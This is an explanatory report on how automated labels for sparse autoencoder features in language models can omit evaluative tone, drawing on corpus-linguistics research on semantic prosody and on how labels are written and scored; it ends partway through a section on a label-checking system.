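# Evaluative meaning that automated feature labels leave out

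## Features, their labels and semantic prosody

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, often break a large language model's internal activity into many small components called features and have a second language model write a short label for each one. Most labels name a topic or a pattern in the text. A label can get the topic right and still leave out that the feature appears mainly where a writer disapproves of something, or that it pushes the model's writing towards praise or blame. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of real text, found the same kind of evaluative pattern in ordinary words decades ago and call it semantic prosody. Few studies have looked for it directly in features, so most conclusions about semantic prosody in features are inferred from related results.

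### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in this way. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models for which the Qwen Team (2026) released interpretability tools in *Qwen-Scope*, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 36 layers.

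A single neuron, one unit inside a layer that outputs one number, is a poor place to look for meaning because it can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, but they seldom interfere with each other because most concepts are absent from most texts.

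Neurons can end up with mixed meanings even without that crowding, and Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show why. In their example, one neuron is either on or off, and each of four equally common concepts determines the next token. If the neuron responds to only one concept, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest. Its average loss, the error that training reduces, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the neuron with mixed meanings.

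So researchers look for directions instead, which are fixed patterns across all the entries of the vector. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for one concept. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

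The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give its two steps as follows:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation, for instance the residual stream at one token after one layer. The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant, and produces a much longer list f(x) with one entry per feature. The function σ sets negative and small values to zero, which leaves only a few entries standing, and each of those gives the strength of one active feature. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. Each column of W_dec is a decoder vector, written d_i: the direction that feature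 i adds to the residual stream when it is active. Written out, the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum,

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

in which nearly all of the M terms are zero.

In its basic form, training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active features, weighted by λ. Neither term measures what a feature means or how it affects the model's output. An SAE can keep any direction that helps it reconstruct activations with few active features, and some of those directions might combine a topic with an attitude towards it, if the two usually occur together in the training text. This is a conjecture based on the form of the objective, which does not show how often this happens.

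Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method scales, training SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activating examples (passages of text on which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked) were nearly all references to the bridge, such as a traveller hoping to see it before sunset. The feature responded more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments.

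### Labels, and what people do with them

An SAE produces numbered directions without names. To name a feature, somebody has to look at its activating examples and work out what they have in common, and there are far too many features to do this by hand. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, worked with SAEs of 16,384 features each. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists public SAEs for the Gemma, Llama and Mistral model families with widths from 16,384 to 262,144 features. Each of these SAEs covers a single layer. Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so even the smallest width gives about a million features for the whole model, and one person spending a minute on each would need more than eight years of full-time work.

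Language models therefore write the labels. An automated label is a short description of a feature, usually based on activating examples. The labelling model receives passages on which the feature was strongly active and is asked to summarise the pattern they share. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out that this approach assumes that an interpretable feature has a meaning that fits into a few words. They question this assumption because a person might recognise a feature from its examples without being able to name it.

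People use the labels to find features. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, has a search on its *Gemma-3-1B* page and a tool for steering elsewhere on the site. Karne describes researchers and auditors who rely on labels from such directories to understand a model, audit its behaviour or change it. Someone worried about dishonest answers, for example, might look up a feature labelled "deception" and watch when it becomes active.

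A label can describe a feature's concept correctly and still omit something its user needs. Karne took features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, kept those whose labels described content, and checked whether they were also active on the same sentence in Serbian. The features failed to activate on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They also failed to activate on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on Serbian in Latin script, although a fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss. The labels indicated neither gap. The experiment is good evidence that correct labels can leave out needed information, but the information missing here was which languages the features covered, so it doesn't show how often the missing part is praise or blame.

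Steering makes the omission matter in a different way. To steer a model is to add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, in order to change its output:

h′ = h + αd

In this formula, h is the residual stream, d is the chosen direction (here the decoder vector of a feature) and α is the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it, and the later layers use h′ in place of h. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a model given an English prompt began to mix Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the features by how strongly the faulty answer activated them, found a highly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. In another case, they amplified a classical-Chinese feature, and the model continued a modern story in a classical literary style.

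The label does not appear in the formula. A user may choose d because of its label, but the whole vector goes into the model, including anything it encodes that the label leaves out.

### Semantic prosody

Dictionary-makers met a similar problem with words. Semantic prosody is the favourable or unfavourable colouring that a seemingly neutral expression gets from the words that usually appear around it. The classic case is the phrasal verb "set in". In 1987 the linguist John Sinclair examined real examples of the verb and wrote of its subjects, "In general they refer to unpleasant states of affairs." Rot and despair are two examples. A paraphrase such as "begin and continue" leaves out this unfavourable colouring. Louw and Chateau (2010), in *Semantic prosody for the 21st Century*, trace the term's first printed use to a 1993 article by Louw, who credited it to Sinclair.

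The most important example here is the verb "cause", which Michael Stubbs, another corpus linguist, drew attention to in the 1990s. The verb seems neutral, since a cause can have any kind of effect, but many of its collocates are negative. A collocate is a word that occurs near another word more often than chance would predict. In the academic section of a large corpus of American English, which contains 26,461 instances of "cause" in its various forms, Louw and Chateau found that the first ten nouns among its collocates were "damage", "death", "disease", "harm", "loss", "injury", "pain", "illness", "cancer" and "deaths". They also searched near the verb for synonyms of "good" and "bad", and found none for "good" and five for "bad", including "severe" and "adverse".

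This is a tendency, and its strength depends on the kind of text. In scientific essays by British students, Louw and Chateau found that "error" and "problems" were the top collocates of "cause", but "change", "flow" and "pressure" were close behind. Semantic prosody can also be positive. Bednarek (2008), in *Semantic preference and semantic prosody re-examined*, collects examples from earlier studies showing that "utterly" and "outbreak" tend to occur with unpleasant words, and "perfectly" and "provide" with pleasant ones. Linguists still disagree about how to define the term and about who decides which collocates are unpleasant.

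A short definition can keep this information. Louw and Chateau quote the entry for "cause" in the Macmillan dictionary, whose editors worked from a corpus: "to make something happen, usually something bad". The first four words would pass as a definition, and a reader who had only those would understand nearly every sentence with the verb in it. But that reader would not know that people seldom use "cause" for good results, as in "the holiday caused happiness".

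Counting pleasant and unpleasant collocates measures the effect only roughly, because it gives "death" and "error" equal weight although "death" is much worse. Valence is how positive or negative a word, text or internal state is, on a numerical scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, "death" would probably fall near the bottom, "change" around zero and "delight" near the top. The verb "cause", judged alone, might also score around zero, while the average for the nouns near it in the American academic texts would be well below that.

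### An invented feature

Suppose an SAE contains a feature labeled "the verb cause" that is active only when the outcome is bad. It is active on "the damage that the storm caused" and "smoking causes cancer", but not on "the delight that the news caused". The model processes text from left to right, so in the smoking example the feature cannot respond to the outcome before the word "cancer". Later sections reuse this hypothetical feature as a test case.

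The feature's label is incomplete but not wrong, since every activating example contains the verb "cause". A labelling model could easily arrive at this label because writers mostly use "cause" for harm, so a few activating examples would look much like randomly chosen sentences containing the verb. Distinguishing a feature for the verb in general from one for its use with harm requires sentences such as the one about delight, which contain "cause" but don't activate the feature. A set of activating examples excludes such sentences by definition.

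It is unclear how many real features resemble this invented one, or how anyone would find out. A user who amplified the invented feature to get more talk of causes and effects might get more talk of damage and disease instead. An auditor who searched a directory for labels about harm would not find it.

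## Deciding what counts as a hidden evaluative loading

The invented "cause" feature is easy to recognise as loaded because its description includes the rule for when it is active. Real features come without such a rule, so to find out how many of them resemble it, a researcher has to define an evaluative loading (a systematic tie between a feature and positive or negative evaluation) and distinguish it from a topic that is merely unpleasant. Linguists have argued about much the same problem in words since the 1990s.

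### An aura, or a reason for choosing the phrase

In 1993 Louw described semantic prosody as a "consistent aura of meaning" that a word takes on from its collocates. On this view, a neutral word that keeps appearing beside unpleasant ones becomes slightly unpleasant itself. Two years later Stubbs wrote that "cause" was close to having negative connotations even out of context.

Louw also thought that a clash between a word's usual contexts and the one it appears in could reveal an attitude the speaker was hiding. In an example Bednarek retells, a speaker mentioned the high reputation of the University of Zimbabwe and called its fifteen links with departments in Britain "symptomatic of" the place. People mostly use "symptomatic of" for problems, so Louw concluded that the speaker really believed the university badly needed help. Bednarek accepts that some clashes work this way, but not all,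 and cites a promotional text that calls Walt Whitman's style "totally modern" and plainly means it as praise. The attitude also doesn't have to be the writer's own. In an example from the linguist Susan Hunston, a careers teacher tries to "condemn" a pupil to a life of nursery nursing. Many people would not think this a terrible fate, and Hunston takes the verb to express how the pupil saw it.

Sinclair used "prosody" differently, to mean the reason a speaker chooses an expression, and he treated it as belonging to a whole phrase. In his example, "budge", people say that a door won't budge to express frustration after they have pushed it and it has stayed shut. The phrase can express this even if none of the words around "budge" is unpleasant. Stubbs, in later work, also described connotation as spread across a stretch of text.

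The disagreement affects what a researcher would look for in a feature. Counting pleasant and unpleasant words near the active token would catch "cause" but could easily miss "budge". Some of Sinclair's prosodies, such as that of an informal invitation, don't fall on a scale from bad to good, so defining loading as positive or negative evaluation leaves them out.

### Whether meaning rubs off

Sam Whitsitt objected in 2005 that words do not take on meaning from the words around them in the way Louw described. "Alleviate", "heal", "relieve" and "soothe" nearly always appear near unpleasant words, yet none of them has become unpleasant. Bednarek adds "tackle", which people use mostly with problems and difficult tasks, even though tackling a problem is good.

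Alan Partington, who has studied many such words, had already noted an exception that covers these cases. A word that opposes or reduces the things it appears with does not take on their positive or negative evaluation. The relief of suffering, for example, is good because it reduces the suffering. The idea that a word takes on the evaluation of its collocates therefore still holds for "cause", which refers to bringing them about. But counting collocates is not enough, since somebody has to know how the word's meaning relates to them.

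Partington and Michael Hoey, another linguist, also offered an account they called priming, in which people learn a word by meeting it repeatedly and come to expect the words that usually appear around it. The evaluative colouring is then in readers' expectations, which psychologists can test, and the word itself doesn't have to change.

Bednarek proposes to split the term, using "semantic preference" for the tendency to occur with words of a certain kind, including good or bad things, and "semantic prosody" for the attitude that an expression conveys. "Soothe" then has a negative preference and probably a positive prosody. The preference is fairly easy to observe, but the prosody takes a good deal of inference. Even the preference depends on who is judging. Stubbs counted "liberal", "leftwing" and "students" among the collocates that many circles would take as negative, but plenty of people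 would not. Dilts and Newman (2006) observe in *A note on quantifying “good” and “bad” prosodies* that the researcher usually decides whether a context is good or bad.

Other researchers define prosody by collocates alone. The psychologists Hauser and Schwarz (2023) say that "lack" has positive prosody because the things people lack, such as skills, power and resources, are good, even though "he lacks skill" is a criticism. In Bednarek's terms, "lack" has a positive preference.

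A feature could have the same gap. For example, the passages around a feature that is active on talk of relief would be full of pain and debt, so anyone who measured only those passages would call the feature negative. But amplifying it might well make the model write something comforting.

### What readers infer from "caused" and "utterly"

Critics, including Hunston and Whitsitt, had pointed out that there was no experimental evidence that prosody influences readers. In the doctoral dissertation *Meaning and the Situated Mind*, Hauser (2017) reports experiments with Norbert Schwarz that were meant to provide it. The experiments compared "cause" with "produce", a verb that has no clear tendency to appear with words for good or bad things.

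The comparison is only useful if the two verbs otherwise mean the same thing. In a pilot study, 40 people wrote definitions of words in sentences and picked out synonyms. Their definitions of "cause" and "produce" did not differ in valence. Of the 21 people who saw "cause", 19 accepted "produce" as a substitute, and all 19 people who saw "produce" accepted "cause".

In the first experiment, 405 people read that a substance either caused or produced "endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue", a made-up outcome they could know nothing about. Asked whether it was good or bad, 72.9% of those who read "causes" chose bad, compared with 48.5% of those who read "produces". When Hauser repeated the test with 391 new readers, the gap was smaller, at 61.4% against 47.9%. Other readers in the repeat saw an outcome that was obviously good or bad, and the verb made hardly any difference to their answers.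 At least 99% called gall bladder infections bad with either verb, and no more than 3% called shrinking tumours bad. Readers seem to have relied on the verb only when they had no other basis for judging the outcome.

In a further experiment, Hauser asked 184 people to complete sentences with openings such as "The workers caused" and "The workers produced", then rate their own endings from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). For neutral subjects like the workers, the average rating was 2.8 after "caused" and 5.3 after "produced". The gap was smaller for well-meaning subjects such as aid workers (5.1 after "caused" and 5.6 after "produced") and for malicious ones such as terrorists (1.7 and 2.4).

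The malicious subjects were included to test whether the effect might come from intention, since "produce" suggests intention more strongly than "cause" does and people mostly intend good outcomes. If it did, the things terrorists "produce" should be rated worse than the things they "cause", but the ratings went the other way. The effect also remained when Hauser controlled statistically for how intentional the outcomes seemed. This is good evidence that intention does not fully explain the effect. But participants rated produced outcomes as more intentional (5.85 against 4.66 out of 7), so the two verbs are not perfect synonyms, and part of the gap may still come from ordinary differences in meaning.

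Words other than "cause" also show the effect. Hauser tested nine pairs of words with 100 participants and found it in seven. The exceptions were the pairs with "lack", whose own meaning conflicts with the tone of the words it usually appears with, and "arouse", a relatively rare verb.

Hauser and Schwarz also tested adverbs. They told 651 people about a man named Daniel whose siblings found him either "utterly" or "totally" changed when he returned, and combined ratings of his warmth, his competence and the change into one standardised score. The average was −0.10 for "utterly" and 0.11 for "totally", a small difference. They treated "totally" as a word without prosody, but the earlier studies that Bednarek collects list it with "utterly" as a word that tends to appear with negative words. If those studies are right, the experiment compared a stronger negative prosody with a weaker one,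 and would understate the effect of "utterly".

### Words that raters call neutral

Even if people react to "cause" in this way, they don't rate the word as negative. On a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), raters gave it 5.13, which is almost exactly neutral. Software that scores the tone of a text often relies on such ratings, so it misses the colouring too.

In two experiments published in 2022, Hauser and Schwarz tested for associations that people do not report. They used evaluative priming, a task in which participants briefly see a word and then sort a second item as good or bad as quickly as possible. People sort "happiness" faster after "love" than after "hate", for example. The first words were verbs that people rated close to neutral but that appear mostly with good words or mostly with bad ones. In one experiment 78 students sorted nouns such as "joy" and "racism",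 and in the other 89 students sorted pictures. Both groups were faster when the item was good or bad in the same way as the words that usually appear with the verb. Verbs with similar ratings but no such pattern of use did not have this effect.

The experiments used existing words, so they can't establish that a word's usual neighbours created its association. The four verbs that usually appear with words for bad things also included "ease", which by Partington's reasoning should not be negative, since easing pain is good. The published results pool the four verbs, so we can't tell whether "ease" behaved like "cause".

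Hauser and Schwarz explain the mismatch with the ratings by distinguishing what people know about a word from what they associate with it. Someone asked about "cause" can reflect that good things have causes too and answer that the word is neutral. The association appears when the same person judges something else, such as endocrination.

A mismatch between what speakers report about an expression and the contexts it appears in would not by itself prove that the expression has a hidden evaluative loading. Charitonidis surveyed speakers of American English about multiword expressions, checked their contexts in large corpora, and found that the survey responses and the contexts were strongly dissociated. Speakers might have associations that a survey doesn't pick up, or they might have none. The priming results favour hidden associations, though only for a handful of verbs.

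An auditor who asks a language model whether each feature label sounds positive or negative makes the same mistake as someone who asks people to rate "cause" in isolation. The label "the verb cause" would probably be rated neutral. To decide whether a feature is loaded, the auditor has to examine the texts it responds to, its direction inside the model, or its effect on the output.

### The same word in another kind of text

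Prosody also varies with register, the kind of text in which a word appears. Kieran O'Halloran, whose work Bednarek discusses, found that "erupted" has a positive prosody in sports reports, where crowds erupt when their team scores, and a negative one in hard news, where violence erupts in a city. In a general corpus, "responsibility for" occurs with bombings, murders and kidnappings, but in a corpus of business English it occurs with budgets, products and decisions.

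Different senses of one word can also differ in their evaluative loading. Bednarek separated 55 literal uses of "short-sighted" in the British National Corpus from 71 metaphorical ones. The literal uses appeared with words like "eyes" and "glasses", and the metaphorical ones with "selfish", "narrow-minded" and "irresponsible". An automatic count would have mixed the two senses, because it matches only the string of letters.

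Averaging over mixed text can hide an evaluative loading. Suppose a feature for "erupted" is active equally often in match reports, where the passages have an average valence of 0.4, and in hard news, where the average is −0.4. The overall average is zero, even though the feature goes with strong evaluation in both kinds of text. A claim that a feature is or isn't loaded should therefore name the kind of text it applies to, which for an auditor would be the kind the model handles in use. Hauser and Schwarz suggest that even "cause" may vary in this way, since scientists may often use it without the negative words that accompany it in everyday language.

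### Where a loading can sit

On a workable definition, a feature has an evaluative loading if it systematically occurs with positive or negative evaluation in a stated kind of text. The loading is hidden if a person who reads the label and is asked what it implies would not mention it. A feature labelled "insults" is loaded, but its loading is not hidden because readers would mention it. The definition relies on what readers would say when asked because, as the experiments with "cause" showed, they may well expect more than they say.

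An input-side loading is an association with evaluation in the texts that activate the feature. Corpus linguists measure this kind of association by looking at a word's collocates. In Bednarek's terms, it is closer to a preference than to a prosody.

A feature may also align with a valence direction, which is a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative content. Its decoder vector then adds some positivity or negativity whenever the feature is active. This geometric alignment doesn't show whether later layers use the added valence. The priming experiments are perhaps the closest human parallel, since they test for an association that appears in neither a word's definition nor its rating.

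A feature has an output-side loading when the text it makes the model write is tied to evaluation. A researcher would look for one by amplifying or suppressing the feature and comparing the resulting text with what the model writes without the change. The experiment in which people finished sentences about workers who had caused or produced something is the equivalent test in humans.

A feature's evaluative loading on the input side can differ from its loading on the output side. The imagined feature for relief would have a negative loading on the input side and quite possibly a positive one on the output side. A feature for "lack" might do the reverse, activating on passages about skill and knowledge while making the model write criticism. Each kind of loading therefore needs to be tested separately rather than inferred from another.

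### Ruling out the topic and the word

A sceptic can argue that most apparent prosody is just plain meaning or topic. The things people kill are often bad, such as pests and enemies, but "kill" is a negative word anyway. One published list gives the twenty verbs with the most positive neighbouring words and the twenty with the most negative, and Hauser judged that nearly half of these verbs were good or bad by definition, like "grant". The same argument applies to some of the experimental evidence. In another of Hauser's experiments, 601 people read about a politician whose legislation had either caused or produced "additional work" for middle-class families. They rated how much the families would like it on a seven-point scale, and the averages were 3.0 for "caused" and 5.3 for "produced". But "work" can mean jobs or chores, and readers may have used the verb to infer which one was meant.

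The sceptic is probably right about many words. Hauser and Schwarz searched 13,772 words for ones whose collocates were clearly pleasant or unpleasant on average and whose own rating differed from that average by at least a tenth of the scale. They found 307, or about 2%. For the rest, the collocates were close to neutral on average or the word's own rating was close to their average. The 2% figure is a rough estimate for English words, and there is no reason to think the share among features is the same.

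There are two other explanations to rule out before deciding that a feature has a hidden evaluative loading. The first is an unpleasant topic. A feature for cancer is active in grim passages, but anyone would expect that from its label. The second is a word that is loaded throughout the corpus. A feature that is active on every use of "cause" will also appear in mostly negative contexts, but only because the verb does.

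Both call for the same comparison, between the passages that activate the feature and all passages that fit its label:

L = (average valence of the passages where the feature is active) − (average valence of all passages that fit the label)

For example, if 80% of the uses of "cause" in a corpus concern harm and have a valence of −0.5, and the other 20% concern something good and have a valence of 0.5, the average valence is −0.3. A feature that is active on every use gets L = −0.3 − (−0.3) = 0. The invented feature, which is active only on harm, gets L = −0.5 − (−0.3) = −0.2. Without subtracting the average, the two features would score −0.3 and −0.5, and both would look loaded.

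Even if the general feature scores zero, steering with it could make the output mention harm, because the model learned from text in which harm usually follows "cause". People likewise finished "The workers caused" with something bad. Such an effect would be an output-side loading, which only a test of the output can detect.

The comparison also leaves one possibility open. A feature might respond to harm of any kind and have the wrong label because its top examples happened to contain "cause". Sentences that vary the verb and the outcome separately can settle this:

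| Sentence | Feature for the verb "cause" | Feature for harm | Invented feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storm caused damage. | active | active | active |
| The news caused delight. | active | inactive | inactive |
| The storm resulted in damage. | inactive | active | inactive |
| The news resulted in delight. | inactive | inactive | inactive |

Only the invented feature needs both the verb and the bad outcome.

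An unpleasant event is different from an unfavourable attitude. A sentence can describe damage without anyone in it disapproving of anything, so a feature that is active on such sentences may respond only to the topic. Suppose a feature labelled "airlines" is active only on passages about delays and lost luggage. "Airline problems" might be a better label, in which case the old label left out part of the topic. One could test this by keeping the event the same and changing the attitude. For example, two passengers describe the same three-hour delay, and one is furious while the other praises the staff for how they dealt with it. If the feature is active on both accounts, it responds to the delay. If it is active only on the furious one, it responds to the disapproval, which "airline problems" would still leave out.

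## How labels are written and scored, and where evaluation drops out

A feature's evaluative meaning is hidden when its label doesn't mention it. To produce labels, software runs the model under study on a large body of text and records where each feature is active. A language model called the explainer then reads some of the passages where a feature is active and writes its label. A second language model, the scorer, tests how well the label predicts where the feature is active.

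Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) released an open-source pipeline of this kind in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and later studies have adapted it. They estimate that writing labels for a million features costs $200, and that scoring them with one of their cheaper methods costs nearly $5,900. Most labels describe the text that activates a feature, though they can also be based on the feature's effect on the output.

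### Which passages the explainer reads

Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over ten million tokens of text. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received 40 activating examples per feature, each 32 tokens long, or about two dozen English words. That may be too short to show what a writer thinks. A passenger's account of a three-hour delay could run for several sentences before showing whether the passenger is furious or grateful. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer passages, and left these for future work.

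The 40 passages can be those on which the feature is most active, or they can be a stratified sample, which divides the activations into bands by strength and takes some passages from each. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples lead to concise, specific labels that often fail to cover weaker activations, while stratified samples sometimes lead to labels that are too broad.

Two features show the trade-off. From the strongest examples of the first, the explainer wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things. A sample from the whole range showed that the feature was also active on "buff" and "Buffy", and the label's accuracy in one test rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For the second feature, the wider sample lowered the score. From the strongest examples, the explainer described passages about food, including "the pleasure or satisfaction derived from it", and the label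 scored 0.89. From the wider sample, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which mentioned neither food nor pleasure and scored 0.54.

An explainer can miss a feature's evaluative meaning whether it is given only the strongest examples or an even sample across activations. If a feature for airlines is most active on company names and only weakly active on complaints, the strongest examples may contain no complaints. If the complaints are all among the strongest tenth of activations, an even sample of 40 passages would include at most four of them, which the explainer could easily treat as chance.

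For the invented "cause" feature, sampling makes no difference because all the activating examples concern harm, and the explainer has no other uses of the verb to compare them with. In the imaginary corpus of the previous section, 80% of the uses of "cause" concerned harm. Forty random sentences with the verb would include about eight good outcomes, and would include none only about once in 7,500 samples (0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00013). Forty passages without a good outcome are therefore strong evidence that the feature is selective. But to use that evidence, the explainer would have to take the absence of good outcomes into account and have a rough estimate of how often they should have appeared.

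### The prompt and the phrase that comes back

Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer to look for patterns that the examples share and to write a "short and concise" description without listing possible interpretations. They mark the active tokens in each passage and give their strengths as numbers. The marks direct attention to particular words, which works well when those words are evaluative. For a feature active on words like "skilled" and "qualified", the explainer wrote that the adjectives convey a sense of capability. Semantic prosody is harder to catch this way because the marked word may be neutral while the evaluation is elsewhere in the passage.

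Paulo and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that instructs the explainer to reason in steps. The explainer lists the marked words, describes what the surrounding text has in common, and then writes the label. In the prompt's worked example, which uses idioms such as "over the moon", the first pass finds only that the marked words belong to common idioms. A check for missed patterns then adds that all the texts convey positive sentiment. The final label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

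Here the instructions correct the omission this report describes. But the longer prompt did not significantly improve the scores (the median in one test was 0.73 with it and 0.74 without), and it took much more computing time, so Paulo and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. The shorter prompt seems to keep the finished label as an example, without the reasoning that led to it. As the arithmetic below shows, the scores barely depend on whether a label mentions tone, so the extra step may have found tone without raising them.

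Short labels leave little room for context. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The labels averaged three words, and only 235 were distinct. The experts labelled 101 features "plural nouns". They also added notes to 70 features, and more than half of these notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". According to the notes, some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra or scientific writing, which the label doesn't indicate.

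McCann expects automated labels to be at least as repetitive, but did not test any. The notes also concern grammar and subject matter, so they don't show whether experts leave out evaluation. Three words can be enough to include evaluation, as in "airline delay complaints". But a length limit restricts what the explainer can mention, and it will probably mention the topic if that is what the marked words have in common.

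### How a label gets its score

The $5,900 estimate is for a scoring method called detection. The scorer reads a label and a handful of passages, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. The score is the share of correct answers. A random label from another feature scores about 0.5, and the median for real labels was 0.74.

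Fuzzing tests labels on individual tokens. The scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which every passage comes from the feature's activating examples and the wrong marks are on random tokens. A label can do well on fuzzing if it identifies the right words, even if it describes their context badly.

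Embedding scores need only a small model rather than a large language model. The model turns the label and the passages into vectors, and the score is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage lies closer to the label than a randomly chosen inactive one. Paulo and colleagues compared each method's scores with human ratings of the labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

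None of these methods excludes tone in principle. The prompts for detection and fuzzing give "text with negative sentiment" as an example of what a label might describe. If a label mentions harm, the scorer can use that information, though whether it helps depends on the passages.

### Two labels for the invented feature

If the explainer labels the invented feature "the verb cause" and someone proposes "the verb cause with a bad outcome" instead, detection should show that the second label is better. This example assumes that the scorer applies both labels perfectly, that one passage in 500 contains the verb, and that a fifth of those passages concern a good outcome.

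Both labels are right about all 100 active passages. Among the inactive ones, the first label is wrong only about those that contain "cause" with a good outcome, which is about one random passage in 2,500. If h is the share of such passages among the inactive ones, its accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − h/2

because half of the passages are inactive. With random passages, h is about 0.0004. If every inactive passage is a sentence like "the news caused delight", h is 1.

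| Label | Scored with random inactive passages | Scored with "cause" and a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "the verb cause" | 99.98% | 50% |
| "the verb cause with a bad outcome" | 100% | 100% |

No real scorer is accurate enough to detect a difference of 0.02 percentage points. Even if ten of the 100 inactive passages used "cause" for something good, the first label would still score 95%.

Sampling inactive passages only from sentences with the right verb would fix this, but scoring the label on ordinary sentences with "cause" would not fix it completely. The first label would be correct for about 80% of these sentences, because the verb goes with harm that often in this corpus. If the verb went with harm 95% of the time, the label would be correct for 95% of them. So a label loses less accuracy by leaving out a word's semantic prosody when that prosody is stronger.

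Fuzzing might do a little better. In "smoking causes cancer", the feature can activate only at "cancer". A scorer given the label "the verb cause" would reject a mark on "cancer", although the mark is correct. But a scorer given the label "the verb cause and its effects" would accept the mark, even though that label doesn't mention harm either.

A label that mentions harm might get a higher embedding score, because passages about damage and disease may lie closer to it. But the same label could also score higher for a feature that is active on every use of "cause", since most of those passages also concern harm. In that case, mentioning harm would raise the label's score while making it less accurate.

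*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a real case similar to the invented one, in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every "stop" still scored high under simulation, an older method in which a language model predicts how active the feature is at each token. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, uses the same feature to explain the opposite mistake, a label that mentions only "stop" after "don't" and so misses "can't stop". The broad label left out a negation rather than an attitude, but it scored well for the same reason.

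### Harder passages

Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive passage seldom contains the relevant word. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that such passages therefore can't show whether a feature responds to the word in general or only in some contexts. They suggest using passages that activate other features with similar decoder vectors.

Later studies have adopted tests of this kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores labels against random inactive passages and against up to 50 passages that activate a feature with a similar decoder vector. Two language models write labels, and each scores the other's. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, to expose labels that are too broad.

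McCann proposes a score based on pairs of features that tend to be active on the same text. The scorer compares a passage that activates only the first feature with one that activates only the second. A good label for the first feature should fit the first passage better. If the label fits both equally well, it scores about 0.5.

These tests could catch a label that leaves out evaluation, but only if the neighbouring features are the right ones. If the SAE also had a feature for every use of "cause", the passages that activated that feature but not the invented one would be exactly those with good outcomes, and the score for the label "the verb cause" would fall to about 50%. If the nearest neighbour were a feature for damage of any kind, the test would instead show whether the label had the right verb. To test tone, a researcher has to select or write passages that differ in tone.

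Paulo and Belrose developed a test that needs no label, but it has the same limitation. A person or a language model reads five passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time across 56 features, where guessing would give 20%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores agreed closely with theirs. The odd passage comes from text that activates other features. For the invented feature, it would almost never contain "cause", so a reader could spot it without noticing that the other four all concern harm.

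A high score is weak evidence even about a feature's topic. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a trained SAE with simpler baselines, including random ones, and found that the baselines were competitive on four standard measures.

### What three experts found in 16,384 features

The closest evidence on how often automated labels leave out tone comes from DECODE, a system that helps people check labels and find out why some are wrong. Kim and colleagues applied it to an SAE with 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Each feature had 20 activating examples from four bands of activation strength, and three labels written by different language models.

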